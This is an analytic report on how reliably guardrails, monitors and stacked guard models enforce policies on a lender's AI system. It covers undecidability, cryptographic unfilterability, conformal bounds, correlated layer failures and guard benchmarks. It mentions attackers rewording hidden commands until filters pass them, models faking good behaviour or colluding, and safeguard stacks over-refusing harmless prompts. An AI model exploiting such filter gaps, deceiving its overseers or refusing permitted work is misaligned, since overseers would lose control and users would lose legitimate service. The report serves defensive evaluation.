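If one application in 1,000 is an attack, one attack in five succeeds and each success costs $50,000, the lender loses at least $10 per application on average, or $100,000 over 10,000 applications. A low error rate on ordinary applications doesn't reduce this loss. The same is true for decidable policies, since the lender may be running an imperfect guard even where a perfect one is possible. The theorem doesn't supply the attack rate, the success rate or the cost per success, so the lender has to estimate them.

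### Stopping actions

Exact enforcement is often easier for actions than for text. A monitor watches a running program and can stop it before its next action. If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, the monitor only has to compare the next action with the list. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact if it observes every action and can stop each one.

An action gate is a simple replacement for a guard that cannot determine from a program's text whether it will ever delete a loan record. The gate blocks any request to delete one, however the program came to make it and even if an attacker manipulated the model into writing the program. It cannot prevent the deletion if the program has another route to the database.

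The advantage disappears if the harm lies in text that the action delivers. The action "send letter" is easy to recognise, but if the policy forbids sending misleading letters, the monitor has to judge the letter's content before it goes out, which is the same problem the guard had.

### Filters that would have to be too slow

Decidability doesn't limit how much computation a check needs, so an exact guard may take too long to be useful. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove results about the computation required, under assumptions from cryptography. They start from the premise that a filter should need less computation than the model it protects. A lender could use an equally capable filter in place of the model.

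Ball and colleagues' main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that take little work to set but a fixed, much longer computation to solve. From such puzzles they construct a model and a source of harmful prompts that cannot be told from innocent ones by any filter that runs much faster than the model. The barrier here is computing time, since a filter that ran as long as the model could solve the puzzle.

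Two variants rule out every filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. One assumes that the model shares a secret key with the attacker and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. The other assumes public-key encryption and needs only the model's public key. For outputs, the paper again uses time-lock puzzles. For any model, it constructs a second model of similar speed and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones.

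Ball and colleagues concede that the models in these proofs are contrived. The theorems show that unfilterable models can exist, but not that any model on the market is one. The possibility matters to a lender that buys a closed model from a company it doesn't trust. The paper's conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety is fair if "achieve" means a guarantee covering every possible model, but filters may still be useful on ordinary ones.

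In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the lender's worries, an AI system writes a complex cost-cutting plan that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. That recommendation would be hard to spot even without cryptography to hide it.

### Statistical bounds from conformal risk control

Many of the lender's rules concern meaning, such as "letters must be respectful". For these rules a proved limit on the average error is often the strongest guarantee within reach. Conformal risk control is a method for obtaining one from any guard that produces a score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, gives the theorem and its conditions. The lender would proceed as follows:

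1. Collect *n* draft letters and have reviewers mark each one as respectful or disrespectful.
2. Run the guard on all of them and record its scores.
3. For each possible alarm threshold, work out *R*, the share of the *n* letters that are disrespectful and would still pass.
4. Choose the least strict threshold that satisfies the rule below, where α is the target.

(*n*/(*n* + 1)) *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

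Here each letter has a loss of 1 if it is a miss and 0 otherwise. The method accepts any loss between 0 and 1, as long as a stricter threshold never increases the loss.

With *n* = 999 and α = 0.01, the rule becomes 0.999*R* + 0.001 ≤ 0.01, so *R* can be at most 9/999. The lender may therefore choose a threshold that lets through at most nine disrespectful letters in the calibration set. Under the theorem, the chance that the next letter is disrespectful and gets through is then at most 1%.

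The 1% limit follows from a counting argument. For the 999 old letters and the new one together, there is a least strict threshold that allows at most ten misses. If the new letter is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the chance that it is one of those misses is at most 10/1,000. The lender can't calculate that threshold, because nobody has labelled the new letter. The rule therefore counts the new letter as a miss and allows only nine among the old ones. The resulting threshold is at least as strict, so the 1% limit still holds.

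The extra term also sets a minimum sample size. Even with no misses, the rule can't certify a target below 1/(*n* + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99 labelled letters.

Conformal risk control can be slightly too cautious. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, found a way to use the allowed error that it leaves unused. In an image-labelling test with a 15% error target, their method raised the average error from 14.21% to 14.95% and reduced the average number of labels per answer from 10.77 to 8.92.

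### What the percentage is a percentage of

The 1% in the lender's example is a share of all drafts. If 1% of drafts are disrespectful to begin with, the lender could switch the guard off and still meet the target. To limit the share of disrespectful drafts that get through, the lender would have to calibrate the guard on disrespectful drafts alone.

It is easy to confuse the share of proposed actions that are carried out and harmful with the share of carried-out actions that are harmful. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a mobile phone, and describes a target of 0.01 as ensuring that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. But its formula counts harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including those the safeguard blocks. If the safeguard allows half of the proposals, up to 2% of the actions the agent carries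 out could be harmful.

The bound also applies only to the average over the calibration samples the lender might have drawn. The lender draws just one, and an unlucky sample produces a threshold that is too loose for as long as the lender uses it. If disrespectful drafts are common enough for the limit of nine to matter, about 46% of samples lead to a true rate above 1%, and about 7% to a rate above 1.5%.

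Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare this version with a stricter one that keeps the true rate within the target for all but a chosen small share of samples. At 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation would allow the lender four misses instead of nine. The stricter threshold causes more false alarms, and Schirmer and colleagues suggest using it when a single violation would have serious consequences and calibration data are plentiful.

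### When the applicants change

The counting argument works only if the old and new letters are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Letters drawn independently from one stable population are exchangeable, but exchangeability fails if a lender calibrates its guard on letters to salaried employees and then starts advertising to the self-employed.

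Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, bound how much a change in population can weaken the guarantee of conformal prediction, the older method that conformal risk control generalises. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a promised probability, called its coverage. When the population changes, the promised coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. By the same reasoning, the lender's 1% limit for the letters becomes 6% if the distance is 0.05. The lender will rarely know this distance, which is hard to estimate for free text.

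A lending rule can by itself change the population it is applied to. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's example, a bank lends to everyone whose credit score exceeds a cut-off, and receiving a loan changes a person's chance of default. Moving the cut-off affects only applicants whose scores fall between the old and new values. Suppose 10% of applicants are in that band and a loan changes their chance of default by 20 percentage points. The distance between the old and new populations is then at most 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02.

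The bank then retrains on the new data, which may move the cut-off again. Mahrous and Di Pietro ask what a bank can promise once this process has settled. They write *L* for how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model. If *L* is below 1, a guarantee is possible but needs about 1/(1 − *L*)<sup>2</sup> times as much data, which is four times as much at 0.5 and a hundred times as much at 0.9. If *L* is 1 or more, no procedure with a finite sample can promise the coverage for every such population unless it sometimes gives an answer that rules nothing out. This is a worst-case result, so the coverage may still hold for a particular bank with a high *L*.

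Researchers have adapted conformal risk control to some of these changes. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives calibration cases different weights, and *Performative Risk Control* (2025) chooses thresholds when deployment itself shifts the population.

Statistical bounds are harder to apply to adversaries. An applicant who keeps rewording a hidden command until it passes the input filter is searching for the filter's mistakes, so the successful application is not a random draw. The calibration data put no useful limit on how often such a search succeeds.

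### Targets that no method can meet

Some error targets are out of reach even with stable applicants. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how many cases a system must hold back. Suppose 20% of the model's drafts contain a wrong figure, and the lender wants at most 5% of the letters it sends to contain one. Let *p* be the share of drafts that it sends. Errors in these letters make up at most 0.05*p* of all drafts. The drafts it holds back can't contribute more than 1 − *p*, even if every one of them is wrong. Together they must account for the full 20%:

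0.20 ≤ 0.05*p* + (1 − *p*).

So *p* is at most 84%, and the lender must hold back at least 16% of its drafts. In general, if the model's error rate is μ and the target is α, the minimum is (μ − α)/(1 − α). A better guard can bring the lender closer to this minimum, but only a more accurate model can lower it. A reviewer needs time to check the held-back drafts, so a lender should calculate this minimum before it promises a target.

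Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. The most successful method certified 80 of them, and none of the 80 exceeded its target on test data from the same source. This is good evidence that the bounds work when their assumptions hold, but also that they often certify nothing. Calibrating on one dataset and deploying on another missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. The new datasets had error rates between 40% and 84% against a target of 10%, so only a system that held back a large share of cases could have succeeded.

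Adjusting the threshold as errors came in didn't bring the error rate on these transfers within the target, and Kotte proves a general result that explains why. If a lender learns about errors only in the letters it sends, and its applicants may change in any way, no procedure that still sends letters can guarantee that the letters' error rate stays within the target. A monitor that also received the correct answers for held-back cases stayed within the target on all 16 transfers. This is a reason for the lender to have reviewers label the drafts it held back as well as the letters it sent.

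### Averages and small groups

A bound on the average error rate only weakly limits the rate in a small group. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that if a category makes up a share *p* of the cases, an overall limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/*p* within it. If one letter in twenty goes to a Korean applicant, the lender's 1% limit allows up to 20% of those letters to be disrespectful and get through, as long as all the others are fine.

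Similarly uneven results appear in medical data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a screening test with a 90% coverage guarantee that held overall. Coverage was about 94% for women and 86% for men. It was 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and 82% for those aged 60 and over, who had the highest risk of disease. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited predictions about Alzheimer's disease and found coverage below target for the high-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target. The shortfalls were concentrated in groups at high clinical risk, while coverage was good for common demographic groups such as men.

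The standard remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves that this controls the average error within every group if the groups don't overlap, and extends the result to some overlapping groups. But each group then needs its own labelled cases. If 50 of the lender's 999 letters went to Korean applicants, the lowest error limit it could certify for them would be 1/51, or about 2%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) raises the same problem for rare conditions and combinations of traits.

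Separate calibration has other drawbacks. In the cardiovascular study, it restored 90% coverage in every group, but the system referred 71% of the oldest patients to a clinician, up from 59%. A lender would also have to know each applicant's ethnicity and apply a different threshold because of it, which could itself be disparate treatment.

### Measured reliability

Most published figures for guardrails are measured reliability, meaning results on one test set. Schirmer and colleagues show how much the choice of test can matter. On a set of harmful texts called FineHarm, their monitor used a classifier trained on examples from the same set and caught almost all the harmful cases. On conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, it used Llama Guard and caught fewer than 80%. The limit on false alarms held in both tests, so a lender could not infer from that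 limit how many harmful cases the monitor missed.

A measured rate is uncertain even for the population that supplied the test cases. If the true miss rate is 1%, there is about a 5% chance that 300 independent tests will show no misses, so finding no misses in 300 letters is weak evidence that the rate is much below 1%.

Statistical bounds also start from a measured rate, but they correct for sample size and make an explicit assumption about future cases. Without that assumption, the rate describes only the cases already measured. Rahman and colleagues therefore use "certificate" only if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases or they have recalibrated. Otherwise, they report how often the system stayed within its budget.

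### Sorting the lender's requirements

The table shows the strongest guarantee the lender can realistically expect for five requirements.

| Requirement | Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Every denial carries a listed reason code. | Exact enforcement | A program checks every denial before it goes out. |
| No decision enters the loan database unless the file holds a credit report. | Exact enforcement | The action gate is the only route to the database. |
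| At most 1% of drafts are disrespectful and get through. | Statistical bound | Reviewers label the calibration letters correctly, and new drafts resemble them. |
| The input filter catches hidden commands. | Measured reliability | Attackers use methods like those in the test set. |
| The stated reason is the true reason. | None from the text alone | The lender has evidence of how the model reached its decision. |

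The wording of a requirement often determines which kind of guarantee it calls for. "No letter may ever be disrespectful" requires exact enforcement of a rule about meaning, which no guard on the market can deliver. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such a rule as a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. The lender can then test whether it is meeting the rule. The lender can also back up a weak guarantee with a strong one elsewhere. The input filter may miss a hidden command to approve a loan, but the gate still won't record the approval if the credit report is missing.

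The last requirement fails for a different reason from the undecidable policies. Two versions of the lender's model could receive the van application and refuse it with identical letters citing high debt, even though one relied on the debt and the other relied on the remark about the Korean church and would have approved the loan without that remark. A guard that receives only the application and the letter must give both versions the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. A faster or more capable guard would have the same problem, because the text it receives doesn't contain the difference between the two versions.

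The lender could rerun the application with lower debt, or without the remark, and see whether the decision changes. That would measure how often the stated reasons are false. The lender could also use a fixed scoring formula instead of the model to make the decision, and ordinary code to take the reasons from the same formula. It could then enforce exactly that the reasons match the decision.

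## What a second layer adds: when the errors of stacked guardrails multiply and when they coincide

A lender whose guard model misses one disrespectful letter in ten might add a second guard with the same miss rate, and expect only one such letter in a hundred to get past both. That expectation depends on an argument with three steps:

1. Each layer misses some forbidden items.
2. The layers fail independently, so a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely.
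3. The share of forbidden items that all the layers miss is therefore the product of their miss rates.

The first step is true of almost any layer that judges meaning, and the third follows from the second by the definition of independence, so the argument depends on the second step. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this step matters. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same circumstances, in which case nine of them add nothing.

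Software engineers tested the assumption that errors are independent long before guard models existed. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program without consulting each other, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the programs had to follow. A vague lending policy could likewise cause all the guards that apply it to fail on the same cases.

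### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose two layers check the same item, with miss rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. The share of forbidden items that both miss is exactly

joint miss rate = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the layers tend to miss the same items. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation. If each layer scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>. Dividing that covariance by the product of the scores' standard deviations (the square root above) gives ρ. For two layers that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% if ρ is 0, 4.6% if ρ is 0.4 and 10% if ρ is 1.

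Whatever the value of ρ, the joint miss rate can't exceed the better layer's own miss rate, because any item that both layers miss is one the better layer misses. Adding a second layer that only passes or blocks items therefore can't increase the misses. But the individual rates don't determine how much it reduces them. If each layer misses 10% of items, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

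For longer stacks, Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives a bound that allows for a common cause. Suppose that in a share γ of cases something may defeat every layer at once, such as a language that none of them can process, and that the layers are otherwise independent. The joint miss rate is then at most

γ + (1 − γ) *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>…*p*<sub>*n*</sub>.

If γ is 1% and the common cause always defeats all the layers, the ten safeguards above fail together about once in a hundred times instead of once in ten billion. An eleventh layer with the same weakness would barely lower that rate. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety systems at the Large Hadron Collider, similarly concludes that when physical barriers are each very reliable, even a small common cause can account for most of their joint failures.

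### One set of rules and four guard models

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often action gates fail together. The test set had 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, with 560 labeled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". The five gates were a set of 174 pattern rules and four general chat models used as guard models (GPT-5.5 and Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). No adversary adapted the actions to the gates during the test.

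The table compares two pairs on the 560 actions that a gate should block.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Opus missed 59 actions. The rules caught 52 of them and Haiku caught only 30, even though the rules missed more actions overall (75, compared with 59 for Haiku). In the formula above, ρ is about −0.02 for Opus and the rules and 0.43 for Opus and Haiku.

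Yang converts such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". If *J* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, the number is

*n* = ln *J* / ln *g*.

The number *n* = ln *J* / ln *g* is how many independent layers, each with miss rate *g*, would produce the joint miss rate *J*. For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 0.105 and *J* is 0.052, so *n* is −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3. Two independent layers would give an *n* of 2, and two layers with equal miss rates that always failed together would give 1. For the rules and Opus, *n* is about 2.1, slightly above 2 because their misses overlapped a little less than expected by chance.

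The other pairs show the same split. The six pairs of guard models scored between 1.2 and 1.6, and the four pairs of rules with a guard model scored between 1.8 and 2.1. Choosing a second guard from another company made little difference. A DeepSeek guard, which Yang tested on two of the three collections of actions, scored 1.3 to 1.4 when paired with each of the other four. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar overlap across more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. According to the paper, such overlap in hiring could systematically shut applicants out of opportunities. If one employer's model wrongly rejects someone, the next employer's model may do the same, even if a different company made it.

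Yang does not conclude that rules and guard models are independent. Seven joint misses are too few to prove it, and none of the four rule pairs passed a test that required near-independence. Yang developed both the rules and the three collections of actions, and patched the rules after some of those actions exposed gaps. On a collection from another team, where every layer missed most of the risky commands, the rule pairs were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

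An independent layer can also miss a lot. On 87 actions from areas that the rules did not target, such as cloud services, the rules missed 46. Even if such a layer's errors are independent of the other layer's, about half of what the other layer misses will still get through. An attacker who knows the rules can do more damage by writing an action that none of them matches.

### Why a layer's accuracy doesn't show what it adds

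Some layers can refer an action to a person instead of blocking or allowing it, and their miss rates depend on how those referrals are counted. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 forbidden actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches, as in the table above, and 9.8% if they count as misses. Yang found that the choice changed five conclusions, and that counting referrals as catches favoured GPT-5.5 every time. For example, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 actions that the three Claude models had all missed, but 8 of the 21 were referrals. The study included no human reviewers, so it can't show which count is right. At the lender, a referral prevents harm only if the loan officer stops the bad decision instead of simply following the model.

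The rules caught more of the forbidden actions that a stack of three guard models had missed than a fourth guard model did, even though the rules and the guard models had similar miss rates on their own. With referrals counted as misses, the rules missed 13.9% of forbidden actions and the guard models missed 13.3% on average. Of the actions that three guards had missed, the rules caught 17 to 28, depending on which three they were, and a fourth guard caught 0 to 13.

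Making one layer more accurate can leave the stack catching no more than it did before. Yang added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The stacks of three guards plus rules caught nothing more, because the guards already caught every action that the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of forbidden actions, yet it still caught two or three that each set of three guards had missed. The lender's purchasing department will usually receive only each product's own miss rate, which can't show how much that product would add to a stack.

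### Shared difficulty or shared mechanism

Layers can fail together even if they have no flaw in common, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that half of all disrespectful letters are hard to detect, and that two guards each miss 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones. Each guard then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both guards miss (0.01² + 0.19²)/2, or about 1.8%, of the disrespectful letters, instead of the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

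If two guards miss the same letters because their designs are similar, choosing a second guard with a different design should reduce the overlap. If the letters are simply hard to judge, that guard may miss them too, and the lender might do better to spend the money on getting more information about those cases.

Yang tried to separate the two causes by scoring each action's difficulty according to how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint failures, depending on which layers went into the score and how referrals were counted. That range is too wide to settle the question, and the unexplained remainder isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured difficulty by how often the unprotected model produced the harmful content. Difficulty measured this way accounted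 for 71% of the average correlation among six safeguards on one model and 34% on another.

A study of voting panels found a much smaller share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it contradicts it. With an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the standard formula for effective sample size gives

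9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes.

The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent voters. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall relative to the simulated panel.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of difficulty. Kohli measured it by how much human annotators disagreed about an item, and Yang by how often other layers failed. A sentence that people find obvious but most models misread is easy by Kohli's definition and hard by Yang's. The tasks also differ, so the lender can't use either percentage to explain why its own two guards fail together.

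### False alarms add up

In most stacks any one layer can block an item, so the stack blocks a permitted item whenever at least one layer raises a false alarm. If the layers are independent and have false-alarm rates *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>*n*</sub>, the stack's rate is

1 − (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *f*<sub>*n*</sub>).

Five layers that each wrongly block 2% of permitted items would together block 9.6% of them if their errors were independent. Correlated errors lower that total, since two layers that wrongly block the same letter delay only one applicant. As long as each layer only passes or blocks, the stack's rate of wrongful blocks is at least that of its worst layer and at most the sum of all the layers' rates.

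Stacks can do worse than this formula predicts when some layers alter the text. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards around an open model and gave it 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Each safeguard, tested alone, led to refusals on between 8% and 39% of the prompts. Across these separate tests, 60% of the prompts were refused at least once, so a deployer would predict that the full stack would refuse 60%. It refused 83%, including 23 prompts that the model had answered with each safeguard on its own. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 other harmless prompts from a collection designed to test for excessive refusal.

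A lender's ordinary letters would cause far fewer wrongful refusals, because both sets of prompts came from tests that probe for them. The model was also old. But the extra layers added very little protection. The best single safeguard, a guard model, let through 3% of the harmful attempts and wrongly refused 26% of the 100 harmless prompts. All seven safeguards together let through 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Against a different kind of attacker, the guard model alone let through 19%, so a deployer can't assume it would always be enough on its own.

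Estimates from separate tests also understated misses. Based on their separate results, the six safeguards other than the guard model should together have let through 47% of the harmful attempts, but they let through 57%. That was still better than the 65% that the best of the six let through on its own.

### Correlated layers can still be worth having

A second layer still reduces misses whenever it catches something the first layer missed, even though the multiplication argument fails. Haiku caught 30 of the 59 actions that Opus missed, which halved the miss rate. If the two models' errors had been independent, the miss rate would have fallen tenfold. In the coding experiment, Ron and colleagues also reduced failures by combining the programs in groups of three and taking a majority vote. The average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million inputs, despite the shared faults.

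Whether the reduction in misses justifies a second filter depends on how many more permitted requests it wrongly blocks. Suppose the lender from the opening section, whose input filter misses 5% of 100 forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 2% of 9,900 permitted ones, adds a second filter with the same two rates. By the formula for joint misses, the second filter catches an extra (1 − ρ)*p*(1 − *p*) of the forbidden requests, where *p* is 5%. It also blocks an extra share of the permitted requests, given by the same expression with *p* at 2% and ρ as the correlation between false alarms.

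| Correlation between the filters | Extra forbidden requests caught | Extra permitted requests blocked | Wrong blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 194 | 41 |
| 0.43 for misses only | 2.7 | 194 | 72 |
| 0.43 for misses and false alarms | 2.7 | 111 | 41 |

If the lender considers a miss fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the second filter is worth adding in the first and third cases but not in the second case. So the worst filter to add is one that misses the same forbidden requests as the existing one does but wrongly blocks different permitted ones.

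### Combining different kinds of mechanism

The results on rules and guard models suggest choosing layers that work in different ways. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* gives the same advice for physical barriers, which are less likely to fail together if they measure different quantities or use different technologies or power sources. Eslamimehr notes that guardrails may share training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) observes that language models used as checkers often fail for the same reasons as the models they check.

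It isn't always obvious which mechanisms differ enough to make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two classifiers, one of them the Jev model that also serves as an input filter, with three general language models at grading material such as essays and chatbot replies. The classifiers return only probabilities, while the language models reason before they answer. Yet on the items where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Using Jev first and sending its uncertain cases to one of the language models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the best possible thresholds. These figures come from grading and may not carry over to safety filters, but they show that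 a different form of output is weak evidence of different errors.

The information each layer receives is a better guide to whether errors will coincide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) illustrates this with assumed detection rates. In its example, requests for documents the user has no right to see pass every text classifier, because the classifiers don't check permissions, and only access control on the documents stops them. At the lender, "show me the file for application 4472" is an ordinary sentence whether or not the employee may open that file, so an unauthorized request would get through any number of text filters but be stopped by a permission check.

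Darapaneni and colleagues also warn that an input classifier and an output classifier can both fail on text in the same language, such as Telugu written in Latin letters. A stack of English-trained filters could therefore have a low joint miss rate overall but still protect some language groups much less well.

Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to seven techniques for alignment, making AI systems behave as people intend. Three of these train a model; one uses human feedback, one uses feedback from another AI, and one uses a weaker supervisor. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the results. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. The table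 lists the seven conditions that Dung and Mai consider and the techniques that could fail under each.

| Condition | Techniques at risk |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the extra cost or lower performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification, possibly debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weaker supervisor, debate, possibly Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | All except debate and Scientist AI |
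| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weaker supervisor, debate, possibly iterated amplification and Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weaker supervisor, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weaker supervisor, debate |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

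The three feedback and supervision techniques are the cheapest to use, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition clearly threatens both. The analysis relies on argument rather than measured failure rates, and it concerns catastrophic risks from very capable systems. Its practical advice still applies to a lender's stacked guardrails. A less reliable safeguard can be the better addition if it fails in different circumstances from the rest.

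To find out whether its layers fail on different cases, the lender has to run the full stack on labelled cases and count how often every layer misses the same one. This takes more forbidden examples than a small pilot usually has. With 50 forbidden letters and the miss rates of Haiku and Opus, two independent guards would both miss about 0.6 letters, while guards that overlap as much as those two would both miss about 2.6. That difference is too small to detect reliably. With Yang's 560 actions, the corresponding numbers are 6 and 29. The lender should also log which model answers each call. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 throughout, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, and for 36 of those the only sign of the switch was the model name in the log.

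## What guard models miss and whom they wrongly block

Layering text filters gives little protection if none of them covers the relevant policy, or if they all misclassify text by or about the same people. In tests, many general-purpose guard models catch only a small share of violations of specialised policies, and their errors depend on the language of the text and the groups it mentions.

### From published policies to test cases

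Researchers who test guard models often draw up their own list of harms. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, started instead from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law, education and human resources (HR). The HR policies come from companies such as Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. The finance documents come from five bodies, among them the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. In most fields, the documents became test cases in four steps:

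1. A software agent finds the documents and extracts their text.
2. GPT-4o turns the text into separate rules, merges duplicates and groups the rules into risk categories.
3. A model with little safety training writes messages that break each rule, some blatantly and some subtly.
4. A model edits each message as little as possible, so that it complies with the rule but keeps the sensitive topic.

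For a rule against age discrimination, the third step might produce an email telling a recruiter to skip anyone over fifty, and the fourth might change it to one asking staff to report recruiters who do that. A guard that reacts only to the topic will either block both emails or allow both, so it will get one of them wrong.

The finished benchmark has over 1,000 rules and 100,000 cases, and about half of the cases are violations. Language models wrote the cases, so real office messages may be messier and harder to judge.

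### What the scores mean

Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards on these cases and reported F1, which combines precision and recall. When half of the test cases are violations, F1 depends only on the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f*).

A guard that flags every message has *r* = *f* = 1 and scores 0.67 on this test, and one that flags messages by coin toss scores 0.50. A useless guard can therefore score 0.6.

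The table gives results for seven of the guards. The HR columns cover the policies of Microsoft, NVIDIA and similar companies.

| Guard | HR: F1 | HR: violations caught | Finance: F1 | Finance: violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 5B (IBM) | 0.846 | 80.4% | 0.850 | 74.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 0.801 | 89.1% | 0.904 | 86.0% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.770 | 72.3% | 0.865 | 77.1% |
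| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 0.557 | 43.3% | 0.641 | 53.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 0.525 | 38.6% | 0.646 | 82.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 0.363 | 23.7% | 0.585 | 60.6% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.044 | 2.6% | 0.000 | 0.0% |

The choice of product matters a great deal here. An employer that used Azure's filter to enforce its conduct policy would catch almost no violations, presumably because most workplace misconduct lies outside the harms the filter screens for. Granite Guardian did best in both fields. Its larger version has the higher F1 on HR policies, but the smaller one catches more violations. By the formula, the larger version wrongly flags roughly one safe message in ten and the smaller one roughly one in three, so an employer would have to decide whether missed violations or false flags are worse.

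Llama Guard 2 caught 82.8% of the finance violations, but it scored slightly lower than it would have by flagging every request. It also flagged 69% to 78% of the safe requests based on three of the five finance documents.

The same arithmetic weakens Kang and colleagues' conclusion that smaller guards are not always worse. They cite Llama Guard 3, whose one-billion-parameter version averaged 0.485 across the benchmark against 0.423 for the eight-billion version. But on requests about European data protection rules, the small version flagged 44% of the violations and 48% of the safe requests, which is no better than chance. The Granite models support the conclusion better, since the smaller averaged 0.774 and the larger 0.749, and both clearly beat chance.

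### Financial services

Most guards score higher on finance than on HR, but the finance scores cover a narrower kind of violation. For finance, Kang and colleagues told a model to look for ways someone could misuse a language model, for instance to launder money or falsify accounts, and to skip rules about routine compliance. They then reworded the malicious requests to sound well-meaning. A good score therefore shows that a guard can recognise a disguised request for help with fraud, but not whether it would stop a loan refusal that breaks a disclosure rule.

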